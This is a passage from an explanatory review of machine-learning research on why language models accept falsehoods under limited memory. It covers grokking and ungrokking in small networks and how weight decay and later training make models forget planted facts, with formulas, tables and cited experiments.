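| 3 bits | Half, free choice | 0.4% | 1.4 |
| 3 bits | Half, fixed in advance | 1.6% | 6 |
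| 1.5 bits | Half, fixed in advance | 12.5% | 46 |

Forgetting can make a model accept more falsehoods or fewer, depending on whether it loses precision or whole facts. Halving the model's memory while keeping every fact makes it store each fact less precisely and accept almost three times as many falsehoods. Dropping half the facts while keeping the same memory cuts the number of falsehoods it accepts to about one-thirtieth.

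The 0.4% figure assumes that the model may drop whichever facts are hardest to fit. In the scheme with the rules, a rule then only has to work for some half of the facts, and many more rules can do that. If someone chooses beforehand which half to keep, the model has 6 bits for each remaining fact, which gives $2^{-6}$, or about 1.6%. In the bottom row, the model loses half its memory and half the facts together, and it accepts the same share of false claims as it did at the start.

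A model can't get these gains by becoming stricter after it has stored everything imprecisely. Suppose it has 3 bits per fact and accepts all the facts and 12.5% of falsehoods. If it then rejects half of the claims it would have accepted, it loses half the facts, because it can't tell which of those claims are true. It still accepts 6.25% of falsehoods, about 16 times as many as if it had given up half the facts when it allocated its memory.

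The memory needed to accept any fixed share of the facts and no falsehoods grows without limit as the number of possible claims grows. Guo and Li conclude that a "reverse Bloom filter", which would sometimes miss a true item but never accept a false one, cannot exist.

### How close real networks come to the limit

To test the log-loss result, Guo and Li trained two-layer transformers to recognise a list of 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The models had 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 weights. Every training step used all the strings on the list and an equal number of fresh strings not on it. Storing the list exactly would take about 58 bits per string, far more than these models could hold.

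When the scores of listed strings clustered at a high value, a visible share of the unlisted strings scored in the same range, as the theorem predicts. The researchers used both sets of scores to estimate how much memory each model was using, then compared it with the minimum needed to produce the same losses. The models used about 12% more than this minimum. In one setting, they used 1.81 bits per string, compared with a minimum of 1.61. With more weight on listed strings, the models recognised them more confidently but also gave high scores to more unlisted ones. With less weight, both sets of scores spread out and matched the predicted shape less closely.

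The theorem assumes that true facts are rare among possible claims. When Guo and Li raised the share of true facts from 0.3% to 3%, the models stayed within 20% of the minimum. At 30%, they used 40–45% more than the minimum.

The other experiment used Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with about 2 billion weights. The researchers left those weights unchanged and trained a small set of added weights (LoRA) to recognise 10,000 identifiers. The identifiers were either random 13-digit numbers or real ISBNs (book numbers). Across twelve runs, memory use was 14–22% above the minimum, and again many false identifiers scored as high as correct ones. The added weights stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits each, compared with about 2 bits per weight in the small transformers. A large model can therefore have very little memory available for a particular set of facts.

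These are good tests of the mathematics, because the researchers trained the models on almost exactly the task in the theorem. They don't show how many of a chatbot's false statements have the same cause. Chatbots mostly learn from text that doesn't label claims as true or false, and they have to produce answers as well as judge them.

### Where the two theories disagree

The theories differ on whether extra memory helps. Under the singleton bound it doesn't, because no amount of memory can supply the birthday of someone who never appears in the training text. In Guo and Li's set-up, each extra bit per fact halves the false acceptances. A source that the model can consult while answering also counts as extra memory. More training text can have opposing effects, because it leaves fewer people unseen but gives the model more facts to store.

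Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, put both effects into one formula. Suppose that every question has $K$ possible answers, and that a model sees the answers to a share $c$ of the questions and stores them in an average of $r$ bits each. If it has to answer everything, then

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; c\,\delta(r) + (1-c)\,\frac{K-1}{K}$$

Here $\delta(r)$ is the lowest error rate that $r$ bits per fact allow. The left-hand term covers facts that the model saw but stored imprecisely, and the right-hand term covers blind guesses about the rest. They give these theoretical values for 5,000 questions, ten possible answers and a total memory of 160 bits:

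| Facts seen and stored | Error on those facts | Error on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1% | 89.1% |
| 500 | 65.3% | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 78.7% | 85.5% |

The model that spreads its 160 bits over 2,000 facts has the highest overall accuracy of these, but it is much less trustworthy than the model that stores 50 facts almost perfectly. It gets about 726 questions right, compared with about 545 for the model with 50 facts. If both models could abstain on every question they had not seen, however, the model with 50 facts would give about 50 right answers and at most one wrong one, while the model with 2,000 would give about 426 right answers and 1,574 wrong ones.

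Abstaining would also take memory, because the model needs a record of which questions it can answer. The formula leaves this memory out. Recording exactly which 50 of the 5,000 questions it had seen would take about 400 bits, two and a half times as much as storing the answers. By Guo and Li's formula, an approximate record at 3 bits per fact would take only 150 bits, but the model would then wrongly classify about 620 of the other 4,950 questions as answerable. If it answered them, it would be inventing facts because of errors in this record, even though the 50 stored answers were nearly perfect.

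Wang and colleagues looked for errors from imprecise storage and from missing facts by fine-tuning language models on invented names, each paired with a random digit. In Qwen3-8B, the error rate on taught names rose as the number of names grew, and a larger set of added weights delayed the rise. In another model, the error rate on names it had never seen stayed close to 90%, the rate expected from guessing, and taught facts became unreliable sooner when the question used new wording. This supports treating the two causes as separate. The experiments measured only errors, so they don't show whether the models would have abstained if given the chance.

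### How much depends on the assumptions

Both theories are about facts without a pattern. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object that in science, known results make some unseen statements much more likely to be true than others. If each candidate a model guesses from has a 50% chance of being true, the model should make one discovery for each false statement. In experiments on materials and DNA sequences, models trained on data with more singletons made more correct predictions about results published after their knowledge cutoff. For facts of this kind, unlike birthdays, a model that never went beyond its training data would avoid errors but also miss discoveries.

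Patterns can also save memory. Wang and colleagues calculate that if each of 250 stored facts answers ten questions, the error on all 5,000 questions drops to 71.6% with the same 160 bits. In their ISBN experiment, Guo and Li gave the false ISBNs realistic opening digits and valid check digits, which removed most of the clues that a model could have used. Their finding that real ISBNs did no better than random numbers therefore doesn't show that patterns don't help.

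The closed-world assumption makes the model's task easier, because the model never has to decide whether an unfamiliar claim might be true. Real users ask about true things that a model has never seen, and the model can reasonably answer "I don't know" but would be wrong to call them false. The set-up also draws false claims at random, but the falsehoods people ask about are often close to the truth or widely believed, so a model may mistake them for facts more often.

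Judging claims is also different from answering questions. If a model has 3 bits of memory per person and accepts every true birthday, it also accepts about 46 wrong dates for each person. Answering with one of the dates it accepts would therefore nearly always be wrong. Storing a birthday exactly takes about 8.5 bits, so the same total memory could instead hold about a third of the birthdays exactly and none of the others.

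Ordinary training does give up rare facts in this way when space is short. It shouldn't under log-loss with equal weight on every fact, but real text mentions some facts far more often than others, and learning the rare ones does little to lower the loss. Guo and Li cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 invented profiles. The largest model, with about 253 million weights, correctly answered only about 40% of questions about people who appeared four times in training, and a model with 7.2 million weights got almost all of them wrong. In the yes/no formula, the improvement from 12.5% to 0.4% depends on the model rejecting the facts it gives up. These models didn't learn to abstain, and wrote fluent, false profiles of the people they had failed to learn.

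## What does grokking show about replacing memorised answers with a rule?

A model that hasn't stored an answer can still be right if it can work the answer out. For example, a model that can add doesn't need to remember that 3,412 plus 95 is 3,507. Researchers have seen small networks replace memorised answers with a rule during training. The network first memorises its training answers and does badly on all other questions. Long after it seems to have finished learning, it switches to a rule that works on both the training questions and new ones. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

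### The original finding

The standard task is modular addition, or addition on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 is 7. The network is given "100 + 20 =" and must output 7. Each number is a separate symbol, and nothing in the input indicates that 100 is close to 101, or even that the symbols stand for numbers. There are 12,769 possible sums. Researchers train the network on some of them and test it on the rest. A network can therefore get a perfect training score by memorising answers, but those answers don't help it on the test.

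In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained transformers with about 400,000 weights on tables like this for a range of operations. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, which is essentially subtraction on a 96-hour clock with the symbols renamed. The model trained on half the table, and its accuracy on that half was close to perfect before step 1,000. Its accuracy on the other half barely moved until step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to get close to perfect, about a thousand times as long.

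The network's loss on unseen equations rose until about step 100,000, so it was becoming more confident in wrong answers. The loss then began to fall. The task gave the network no way to abstain. Like the language models that invented profiles of people they had failed to learn, it produced confident errors on questions that its stored answers didn't cover.

The delay before the network generalised was longest when the training set was barely large enough. In experiments on combining rearrangements of five objects, when 25–30% of the table of equations was used for training, removing 1% of the data increased the time needed to generalise by 40–50%. With much more data, accuracy on seen and unseen equations rose at almost the same time. With weight decay, the network needed less than half as much data as it did with most other changes the researchers tried.

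### What changes inside the network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the rule that a small transformer learns for addition modulo 113. They trained it with weight decay on 30% of the sums, about 3,800. The trained network treats each number as a position on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It then scores every possible answer $c$ roughly as

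$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers to be added and each $k$ is a frequency, the number of times the 113 numbers wrap around the circle. For the right answer, $a+b-c$ is 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1. With a single frequency, some wrong answer would always score 0.998, which is almost a tie. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they all count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

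Once they had identified the rule, the researchers could track it separately from the memorised answers. They measured how well the network did on all sums using only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training sums without them. This revealed three stages (an epoch is one pass through the training data):

| Epochs | Memorised answers | Rule | Accuracy on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|
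| 0–1,400 | Form | Not yet in use | Low |
| 1,400–9,400 | Matter less and less | Forms | Still low |
| 9,400–14,000 | Weight decay removes what is left | Gets stronger | Jumps to nearly 100% |

The jump in accuracy on unseen sums comes in the last stage, which the researchers call clean-up. The rule has already formed by then, but the remains of the memorised solution probably still add high scores for wrong answers. In this case, forgetting makes the network more accurate because the memorised solution was causing errors.

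The finished network retains little of the memorised answers. When the researchers removed the rule's contribution, the network's loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 it would get by guessing evenly among 113 answers. When they kept only the rule's frequencies in the output, the loss fell by 70%. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports the same three stages in networks that learn group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition, and the jump again came during clean-up.

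### Why a rule can cost less than a list

In grokking, training replaces a memorised list of answers with a rule, even though the list already gives every training answer correctly. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that this happens because the rule needs smaller weights to reach the same confidence.

A network computes a raw score for each answer and converts the scores into probabilities. Once all the training answers are right, making the scores larger still lowers the loss a little, but this usually takes larger weights, and weight decay shrinks the weights. Varma and colleagues use "circuit" for a mechanism inside the network that turns a question into scores, and they call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores from small weights. If a network has both a memorising circuit and a more efficient generalising one, it can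 produce equally large scores with smaller weights by relying more on the generalising one.

The delay occurs because the generalising circuit takes longer to learn than the memorising one. The researchers showed this in a simple simulation with two ready-made circuits. Generalisation came late when the generalising circuit was more efficient but slower to learn. It never came when they made that circuit less efficient, and it came without a delay when both circuits were equally quick to learn.

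Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. Suppose training has found the most efficient solution for $D$ examples, and we add one more. A circuit that has learned the rule already gets the new example right, but one that memorises has to change its weights to fit it. The new solution can't be more efficient than the old one, because it also fits the first $D$ examples and training would already have found it. Memorising therefore needs larger weights as $D$ grows, while the rule needs the same weights throughout.

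Let $P$ be the size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) that a circuit needs for a given level of confidence. Varma and colleagues write weight decay as a penalty added to the training loss $L$:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \frac{\alpha}{2} P^2$$

Two circuits that are equally confident in the training answers have the same $L$, so the one with the smaller $P$ has the lower total. The critical dataset size $D_{\text{crit}}$ is the point at which they are level:

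$$P_{\text{mem}}(D_{\text{crit}}) = P_{\text{gen}}$$

The critical size does not depend on the strength of weight decay, $\alpha$, because $\alpha$ multiplies both penalties. For example, if the rule needs a $P^2$ of 1,000 and each memorised example adds 1, the critical size is 1,000 examples for any weight decay above zero.

To test the claim about weight size, the researchers trained some networks on sums with random answers, which a network can only memorise, and others on so much real data that nearly all of their output came from the rule. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same scores, while the networks with the rule did not. Both results varied a good deal between runs with different random starting weights.

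### Making a network lose its rule

The theory predicts that a network that has already grokked will return to memorising if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, because memorising so few answers is more efficient than using the rule. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking.

After training on all 12,769 sums, the networks continued training on only a small subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other sums fell from 100% to nearly zero, while accuracy on the subset stayed perfect. The drop was steep, and subsets of 800–1,000 sums left accuracy on the other sums at around 70%. As predicted, the final accuracy depended on the size of the subset and not on the strength of weight decay, and the curves for different strengths almost coincided. Other arithmetic and permutation tasks gave similar results, and the strength of weight decay made no difference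 on most of them.

Ungrokking is a harmful kind of forgetting, in which a network replaces a rule that was always right with memorised answers that fail on every other input. It happens when the training data no longer includes enough examples to favour the rule, even if nothing in the data contradicts it. If the same holds in larger models, weight decay won't reliably turn memorised answers into rules, because it pushes a network towards whichever solution fits the current data with smaller weights. When a rule covers only a few rare cases, memorising them may take smaller weights than learning the rule.

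The evidence for the other prediction, semi-grokking, is weaker. Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture of them. Of 200 runs on 1,500 to 2,050 sums, at least six ended with intermediate accuracy on unseen sums, such as 83%. Many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully, and the researchers suspect that more training would have improved many of the six. The theory also allowed networks to settle on one circuit or the other, so finding no mixtures would not have refuted it.

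The critical size also varies. A network trained from random weights on about 2,000 sums reached roughly the same accuracy as ungrokked networks trained on fewer than half as many. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size an oversimplified concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, still explains grokking by competition between circuits and counts both predictions as confirmed. This seems fair for ungrokking but is rather generous for semi-grokking.

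### Grokking without weight decay

A bigger problem for the theory is that it relies on weight decay, which Power and colleagues didn't use in their famous run. Yet the networks Nanda and colleagues trained never grokked without weight decay or some other restraint on the weights. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces the difficulty of grokking without such restraints to rounding errors.

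After a network has fitted its training data, most of each gradient step just scales up all the raw scores slightly, which lowers the loss without changing any answer. As the scores grow, the gaps between them widen. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds $1 + 0.00000004$ to exactly 1, so once the right answer's score is about 17 higher than another answer's, the other answer no longer affects the computed loss. When this has happened to all the wrong answers, the loss is exactly zero and the useful part of the gradient disappears. Learning then stops, sometimes before the network has made any progress on unseen cases.

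Prieto and colleagues replaced the function that turns scores into probabilities with one that grows more slowly. Networks then grokked without weight decay on modular addition and two other common test tasks, while the total size of their weights increased substantially. Grokking therefore does not require the weights to shrink. But the memorised part could still lose influence relative to the rule while the total grows, so some kind of clean-up may still take place.

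They also tried removing the part of each gradient step that only scales the existing weights. With this change, networks generalised without a long period of memorising first, and one reached 100% accuracy on unseen subtractions within 400 steps. On this account, weight decay helps mainly by limiting the growth of the scores. Varma and colleagues had already conceded that their explanation was incomplete and suggested that ordinary gradient descent might have an effect similar to weight decay. Both accounts can be partly right, since Varma and colleagues address which solution the network ends up with, while this one addresses why learning stalls.

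### Collapse after very long training

A network trained without weight decay may later lose the rule it learned. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, trained a small network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for 10 million steps, far longer than usual. Accuracy on new images peaked at around a million steps and then fell to about 50%, while accuracy on the training images stayed perfect. They call this anti-grokking. Unlike in ungrokking, the training data never changed. Varma and colleagues' theory doesn't cover this result because the network was trained without weight decay.

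A follow-up, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026), found a similar decline in modular addition, where average accuracy on unseen sums fell from 97% to 68%. Prakash and Martin describe both declines as a return to chance, but chance would be 10% for ten digits and about 1% for the sums, so the networks kept part of what they had learned.

In the digit network, the collapse came with a few abnormally large weights and patterns in the weights that looked like particular digits. Prakash and Martin take this as a sign that the network had begun to memorise individual training images again. A small amount of weight decay largely prevented the collapse, with accuracy slipping a little from its peak and then holding steady. So weight decay may help keep a general solution in place even if a network can find one without it. This evidence comes from two small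 tasks, and few developers would train for so long on so little data.

### Does memorising have to come first?

A network with enough capacity to memorise its training data does not always grok. Song and Ye trained networks of many sizes on modular division to test whether those with enough capacity would grok and those without it would have to find the rule straight away. They had measured a capacity of 0.785 bits per weight, so memorising half the table for division modulo 113 should take about 55,000 weights. Networks with well over the required capacity could still generalise without any delay.

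A network's learning speed predicted grokking better than its storage capacity did. Song and Ye timed how long networks of different sizes took to learn division and to memorise the same amount of random information. Larger networks did both faster, but memorising time fell more steeply with size. Grokking became consistent at around the size where memorising became faster than learning division. Across ten versions of the task, the predicted and actual sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, although the actual size was typically about 32% smaller than predicted. The method also predicted that no network of any size would grok consistently on clocks with more than about 168 hours. There were five exceptions, at 173, 181 and 191 hours, and none at 193, 197 or 199.

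Whether a network memorises first also depends on how the task is presented. When Prieto and colleagues gave each number a 14-digit binary code instead of its own separate input, memorising became harder, and accuracy on seen and unseen sums rose together. A network can evidently learn a rule without first storing the answers. Forgetting is then needed only when a network memorises the answers faster than it learns the rule.

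### Grokking in language model training

Language models usually process most of their training text about once, whereas the networks above processed the same few thousand examples thousands of times. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) looked for similar delays in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion weights. It compared ten versions of the model saved at regular intervals during training, using text and test questions on mathematics, code, common sense and science.

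The loss on different groups of training text levelled off at different times, and accuracy on the test questions most similar to each group improved later, so accuracy did not jump all at once. Groups whose loss levelled off late tended to have a longer delay before accuracy improved. OLMoE sends each input through some of its many sub-networks, and after the loss had levelled off, related inputs came to use more similar sets of sub-networks. This similarity tracked test accuracy much better than the training loss did.

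The likeness to grokking is fairly loose. Li and colleagues count a passage as memorised if its loss is low and stays low, which can happen before the model has trained on the passage and doesn't mean that the model can recite it. They also concentrated on test questions that the model ended up answering correctly, and with ten saved versions, any two quantities that rise steadily will correlate well. The results suggest that a language model can go on finding shared structure after its loss has levelled off. But the results are not evidence that the model discarded stored facts, because the loss on the memorised text stayed low.

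### Where no rule exists

Clean-up does no harm in modular addition because the rule reproduces every memorised answer that the network discards. Nanda and colleagues' network still got all its training sums right afterwards, though it now computed the answers differently. If forgetting is defined as a rise in loss, the network had not forgotten any of the sums.

Whether a network can safely forget memorised answers depends on the rules it has learned. A birthday has no rule behind it, and neither do the random answers that Varma and colleagues used to isolate memorising. If a network forgets such answers, it has nothing to replace them with. Power and colleagues found by accident that the same can happen when a rule does exist. Their networks never learned to generalise the operation $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97 within the training time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table, and were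 left with a memorised list. To such a model, they write, the data is "effectively random".

Many sets of facts mostly follow a rule but include exceptions. Adding "-ed" gives the past tense of most English verbs, but a model that kept only this rule would write "goed" instead of "went". Networks can learn exceptions that follow a pattern. Power and colleagues' networks learned an operation that meant division when one of the numbers was odd and subtraction when it was even. But exceptions without a pattern have to be memorised, and a model that forgets them will give the regular answer instead, which is wrong but looks plausible.

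The grokking experiments also protect memorised answers in a way that language model training doesn't. Nanda and colleagues' network trained on all its training sums at every step. If it had lost an answer that the rule couldn't supply, the loss would have risen at once, and the next steps would have restored the answer. A language model may train on a chemist's birthday once and then on other text until the end, while weight decay keeps shrinking the weights that store the date.

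## What does weight decay make a language model forget?

Training a language model once on a fact, such as a chemist's birthday, changes its weights slightly, and weight decay shrinks that change at every later step. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2025), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues calculated how much of such a change remains at the end of training and tested whether models forget that fast.

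### Adding up the updates

Let $\eta$ be the learning rate, $\lambda$ the strength of the decay and $g_t$ the gradient at step $t$, after AdamW has rescaled it. With a constant learning rate, a weight that starts at $w_0$ has this value after two steps:

$$w_2 = (1-\eta\lambda)^2\, w_0 - (1-\eta\lambda)\,\eta\, g_1 - \eta\, g_2$$

The second step has shrunk the first update once, and the two steps together have shrunk the starting weight twice. Continuing to step $T$, with a learning rate $\eta_t$ that may differ from step to step, gives

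$$w_T = c_0\, w_0 - \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\, \eta_t\, g_t, \qquad c_t = \prod_{i=t+1}^{T} (1 - \eta_i\lambda)$$

The final weight is therefore a weighted sum of its starting value and all the updates. Each update has a multiplier $c_t$, the product of (1 − learning rate × decay) over all later steps. Bordt and colleagues call $c_t$ the cumulative weight decay.

A weight decay of 0.1 is a common default. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003, each step multiplies every earlier update by 0.99997, so a fraction of about $e^{-0.00003n}$ of an update remains after $n$ steps.

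| Later steps | Share of the update left, decay 0.1 | Share left, decay 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 74% | 5% |
| 25,000 | 47% | 0.06% |
| 33,000 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 154,000 | 1% | Practically none |

In most real runs, the learning rate falls towards the end. It scales both the updates and their decay, so late updates start out smaller but also shrink less. An update falls to a share $\epsilon$ of its original size after about $\ln(1/\epsilon)/(\lambda\bar{\eta})$ steps, where $\lambda$ is the weight decay and $\bar{\eta}$ is the average learning rate.

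These shares don't translate directly into remembered facts. *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) describes a system that writes facts about a user into a model's weights, then deliberately scales those changes down. With 90% of a change left, the model still answered 88–96% of questions about the facts. With 70% left it answered at most 19%, and with 50% left it answered none. This differs from decay during ordinary training, but it suggests that a model can lose a fact long before the update behind it has disappeared.

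### How fast models forget planted questions

Bordt and colleagues measured forgetting by planting test questions and their answers in the training text of a model with 124 million weights. The questions came from seven standard tests, mostly of common sense and school science. Each appeared between 4 and 144 times, all within one early stretch of 2.5 billion tokens, and 10,000 other questions were kept out of the text for comparison. After another 2.5 billion tokens of ordinary text, the model still did better on the planted questions than on the others, but after 12.5 billion it did no better, even on the questions it had seen 144 times.

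They repeated the experiment on OLMo-7B, an open language model with about 7 billion weights, starting from a version saved partway through its training. Adding each question from four tests to the training data four times raised accuracy on those tests by an average of 17 percentage points. After 25,000 more training steps, 87% of that gain had disappeared. The model was no longer measurably better than before on two of the tests, and was still about 2 points better on the other two.

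These tests are multiple-choice, so the models couldn't abstain. When a model forgot a planted answer, it went back to the option it would have chosen if it had never seen the test. It lost right answers as a result, but only ones that it had gotten from seeing the test.

To test whether decay causes the forgetting, the researchers took the small model just after the planting and continued its training with four strengths of decay, changing nothing else. Stronger decay made it forget faster. The chart showing the process had to cover 62,500 steps at a strength of 0.1, but only 120 at the strongest setting. At all four strengths, the advantage on planted questions shrank faster than the cumulative weight decay.

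### Forgetting without decay

Something other than decay must also cause forgetting, and the obvious candidate is interference from new training. When Bordt and colleagues set decay to zero, the small model still forgot most of the questions they had planted, though somewhat more slowly. The difference was clearest for questions it had seen 144 times. When they trained the model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens after the planting, the forgetting levelled off before it was complete, so new text seems to matter a good deal.

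A smaller version of OLMo, with about 1.2 billion weights, lost 96% of its gain from planted questions within about 3,500 steps. As a rough comparison, decay alone would leave 90% of an update in place after that many steps with the settings in the table. The larger model needed about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget as much, which happens to be the ratio between the two models' numbers of weights.

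*Octen-WebGR* (2026) measured forgetting in a model trained without weight decay to produce the identifier of the right web page for a query. The model had half forgotten a pairing of query and page once the learning rates of all later steps added up to about 0.42. Over the same steps, a weight decay of 0.1 would have shrunk the original update by only about 4%. At least in that system, the usual amount of decay would add little to the forgetting already happening.

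### Why the estimates for large models are rough

The cumulative weight decay depends only on the learning rates and the strength of decay, so anyone who has those numbers can calculate it, even for a training run too expensive to repeat. Bordt and colleagues calculate that the updates from the first 40% of training have practically vanished from the final weights of OLMo-7B. For Llama 3 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, the same is true of the first 10%. They conclude that both models have probably forgotten the text they were trained on in those periods.

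The researchers call this analysis heuristic, with good reason. It assumes that models forget at least as fast as their updates decay, which they had checked directly only in the model with 124 million weights. For Llama 3, they also had to assume a decay of 0.1. And an early update can affect the final model after its own term has vanished, because every later gradient depends on the weights that the early update helped to set. For example, a model probably learns much of its grammar in the first tenth of training, and it doesn't lose that grammar by the end because later text keeps renewing it.

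A birthday that appears only once isn't renewed this way, so the estimate seems more plausible for it. But Bordt and colleagues tested only benchmark questions, in the exact wording they had planted. They warn that models may forget random strings and uniquely identifying information at a different speed, and a birthday is more like those than like a common-sense question.

### How often a fact has to come back

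If decay keeps wearing a fact down, the model can only keep it by meeting it again. Gao, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Learning Under Forgetting*, calculate how often that has to happen in a simplified model in which each fact has its own separate strength. Each step removes a share $d$ of that strength. A step includes the fact with probability $p$, and when it does, it closes a share $r$ of the gap between the current strength and full strength. If $d$ is small, the average strength settles at about

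$$\frac{r\,p}{d + r\,p}$$

of full strength. For illustration, take $d = 0.00003$, as in the table above, and suppose that each exposure closes a tenth of the gap. A fact that comes up every 370 steps or so then settles at 90% of full strength. One that comes up every 3,300 steps settles at 50%, and one that comes up every 33,000 steps settles at only 9%.

The formula doesn't account for whether the fact is true or important. Gao and colleagues say that superficial patterns may survive because they are frequent, while rare but meaningful facts may need another mechanism to preserve them. A popular misconception would outlast a chemist's real birthday, though a misprinted birthday that appeared once would also fade. Among statements that a model reads only once or twice, decay should remove true and false ones at about the same rate, which lowers the number of right answers without making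 the remaining memories any more accurate.

Timing matters as well as frequency. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, questions spread as evenly as possible throughout training had the strongest effect on the final model, stronger even than questions concentrated near the end. This looks like the benefit students get from spacing out their revision, although the researchers found it somewhat unexpected.

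The closest evidence on the long tail concerns rare words. Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, trained models with 270 million to 3 billion weights on film reviews, using different strengths of decay. They compared the ordinary training loss, in which common tokens dominate, with an average that counts every distinct token equally:

| Decay | Ordinary loss | Loss with every token counted equally | Accuracy, counted the same way |
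|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 | 98.80% |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 | 98.78% |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 | 98.76% |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.163 | 98.71% |

The loss on rare tokens more than doubled, but a developer who watched only the ordinary loss would see little change. At the default weight decay of 0.1, though, the damage was slight, and accuracy barely changed even at 1.0. The models still ranked the right token first, but with less confidence. Pinto and colleagues measured this on the training text, so the results show how firmly the models had memorised rare tokens, not how well they would use those tokens in new text.

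Models also underestimate rare tokens for reasons other than weight decay. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) tested three common training methods on an artificial language and found that all three gave rare tokens less probability than their real frequency. AdamW, the one with weight decay, underestimated them slightly less than the other two.

### Memorised passages that decay hardly touches

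*Don't Forget!* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), a study of the Pythia family of open language models, complicates the idea that weight decay mainly hurts what is rare. It examined passages that the finished models could recite, meaning that a model given 32 tokens would produce the next 32 exactly. Half of these passages had appeared more than five times in the training text, and the others at most five times.

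The researchers split each training update into parts and calculated how much each part changed the loss on a passage. The part that comes from weight decay changes it by roughly

$$\Delta \ell \approx -\eta\lambda \sum_w w\, \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the passage and the sum runs over all the weights. A positive result means that shrinking the weights makes the passage harder to recite.

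Weight decay and updates from other text kept weakening the models' memory of frequent passages, mostly in the lower layers. The models could still recite these passages at the end of training because repetition kept restoring them. Their memory of rare passages weakened much less. In the second half of training, decay had almost no effect on the rare passages, apparently because the models had stored them in a way that other updates didn't disturb. The weakening was smaller in larger models, and in the largest ones, decay slightly improved recitation on average.

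This result doesn't show that rare text is generally safe, because Eichin and colleagues chose rare passages that the finished models could recite. Finished models can't recite most rare passages. The study also used just 32 passages of each kind per model and reconstructed the updates from saved versions of the models, since the original updates weren't available. And Pythia's weight decay was only 0.01. At a constant learning rate of 0.0003, that would leave 65% of an update in place after all 143,000 training steps, so the passages faced much weaker decay than they would in a model with the usual setting.

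### Does restraining a model stop it from reciting?

Weight decay is one of several regularisers, which are restraints on training that developers use to discourage memorising. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) compared three other regularisers with three kinds of fine-tuning and eleven unlearning methods, using a set of small models built for the purpose, called TinyMem. The researchers trained some of these models on number sequences that follow a rule, and randomly altered a few of the sequences by adding or subtracting 1 in places. They then gave each model the correct start of an altered sequence and checked whether it recited the altered numbers.

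These are the results for one such model. For the regularisers, the time is what they added to the original training.

| Method | Altered sequences recited | Accuracy on the rule | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these methods | 34.7% | 97.0% | – |
| Regulariser: limit how strongly each layer can amplify its input | 0.05% | 96.8% | 4 hours |
| Regulariser: skip examples with a high loss | 12.0% | 95.3% | 26 minutes |
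| Regulariser: give each example its own weights, then delete them | 0% | 41.6% | 85 minutes |
| Fine-tuning on unaltered sequences | 0% | 97.0% | 25 seconds |
| Unlearning (BalancedSubnet) | 0.06% | 96.1% | 6 seconds |

The first regulariser worked here but was extremely slow. It failed in a similar model trained on Wikipedia text, which recited 16.5% of the altered passages with the regulariser and 13.1% without it. Fine-tuning worked on the Wikipedia model too, but took about an hour. BalancedSubnet searches for weights that matter for reciting the unwanted sequences but not for other text, and sets them to zero. In the largest Pythia model tested, it also cut recitation of a set of known memorised passages from 89% to 7%, but made predictions on other text somewhat worse.

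Sakarvadia and colleagues conclude that regularisers are slow and unreliable against verbatim memorisation. They didn't test weight decay separately, but they trained all their small models, including those in the first row, with a penalty on large weights that works much like it, and the models still reproduced many of the altered sequences. The altered numbers are also an easy case for forgetting, because a model that loses them can use the rule instead, as in grokking. They didn't test what a model outputs about a fact after losing the passage that contained it.

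### Worse at prediction, better at learning

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found a reason to use more weight decay, despite the drawbacks described above, which might lead developers to use as little as they can. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, they trained models with 0.5 to 4 billion weights using different strengths of decay, then fine-tuned each one on twelve tasks, including mathematics, medical questions, reading comprehension and refusing harmful requests.

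Models trained with more weight decay than the default of 0.1 did better after fine-tuning. The best decay for reasoning tasks was 1.0 with 20 training tokens per weight and 0.3 with 140. The extra decay sometimes helped even when it had made the original model worse. For example, billion-weight OLMo-2 models trained on 140 tokens per weight had a loss on unseen text of 2.609 with a decay of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0. After fine-tuning, the models with 0.3 and 1.0 were both noticeably better than the one with 0.1.

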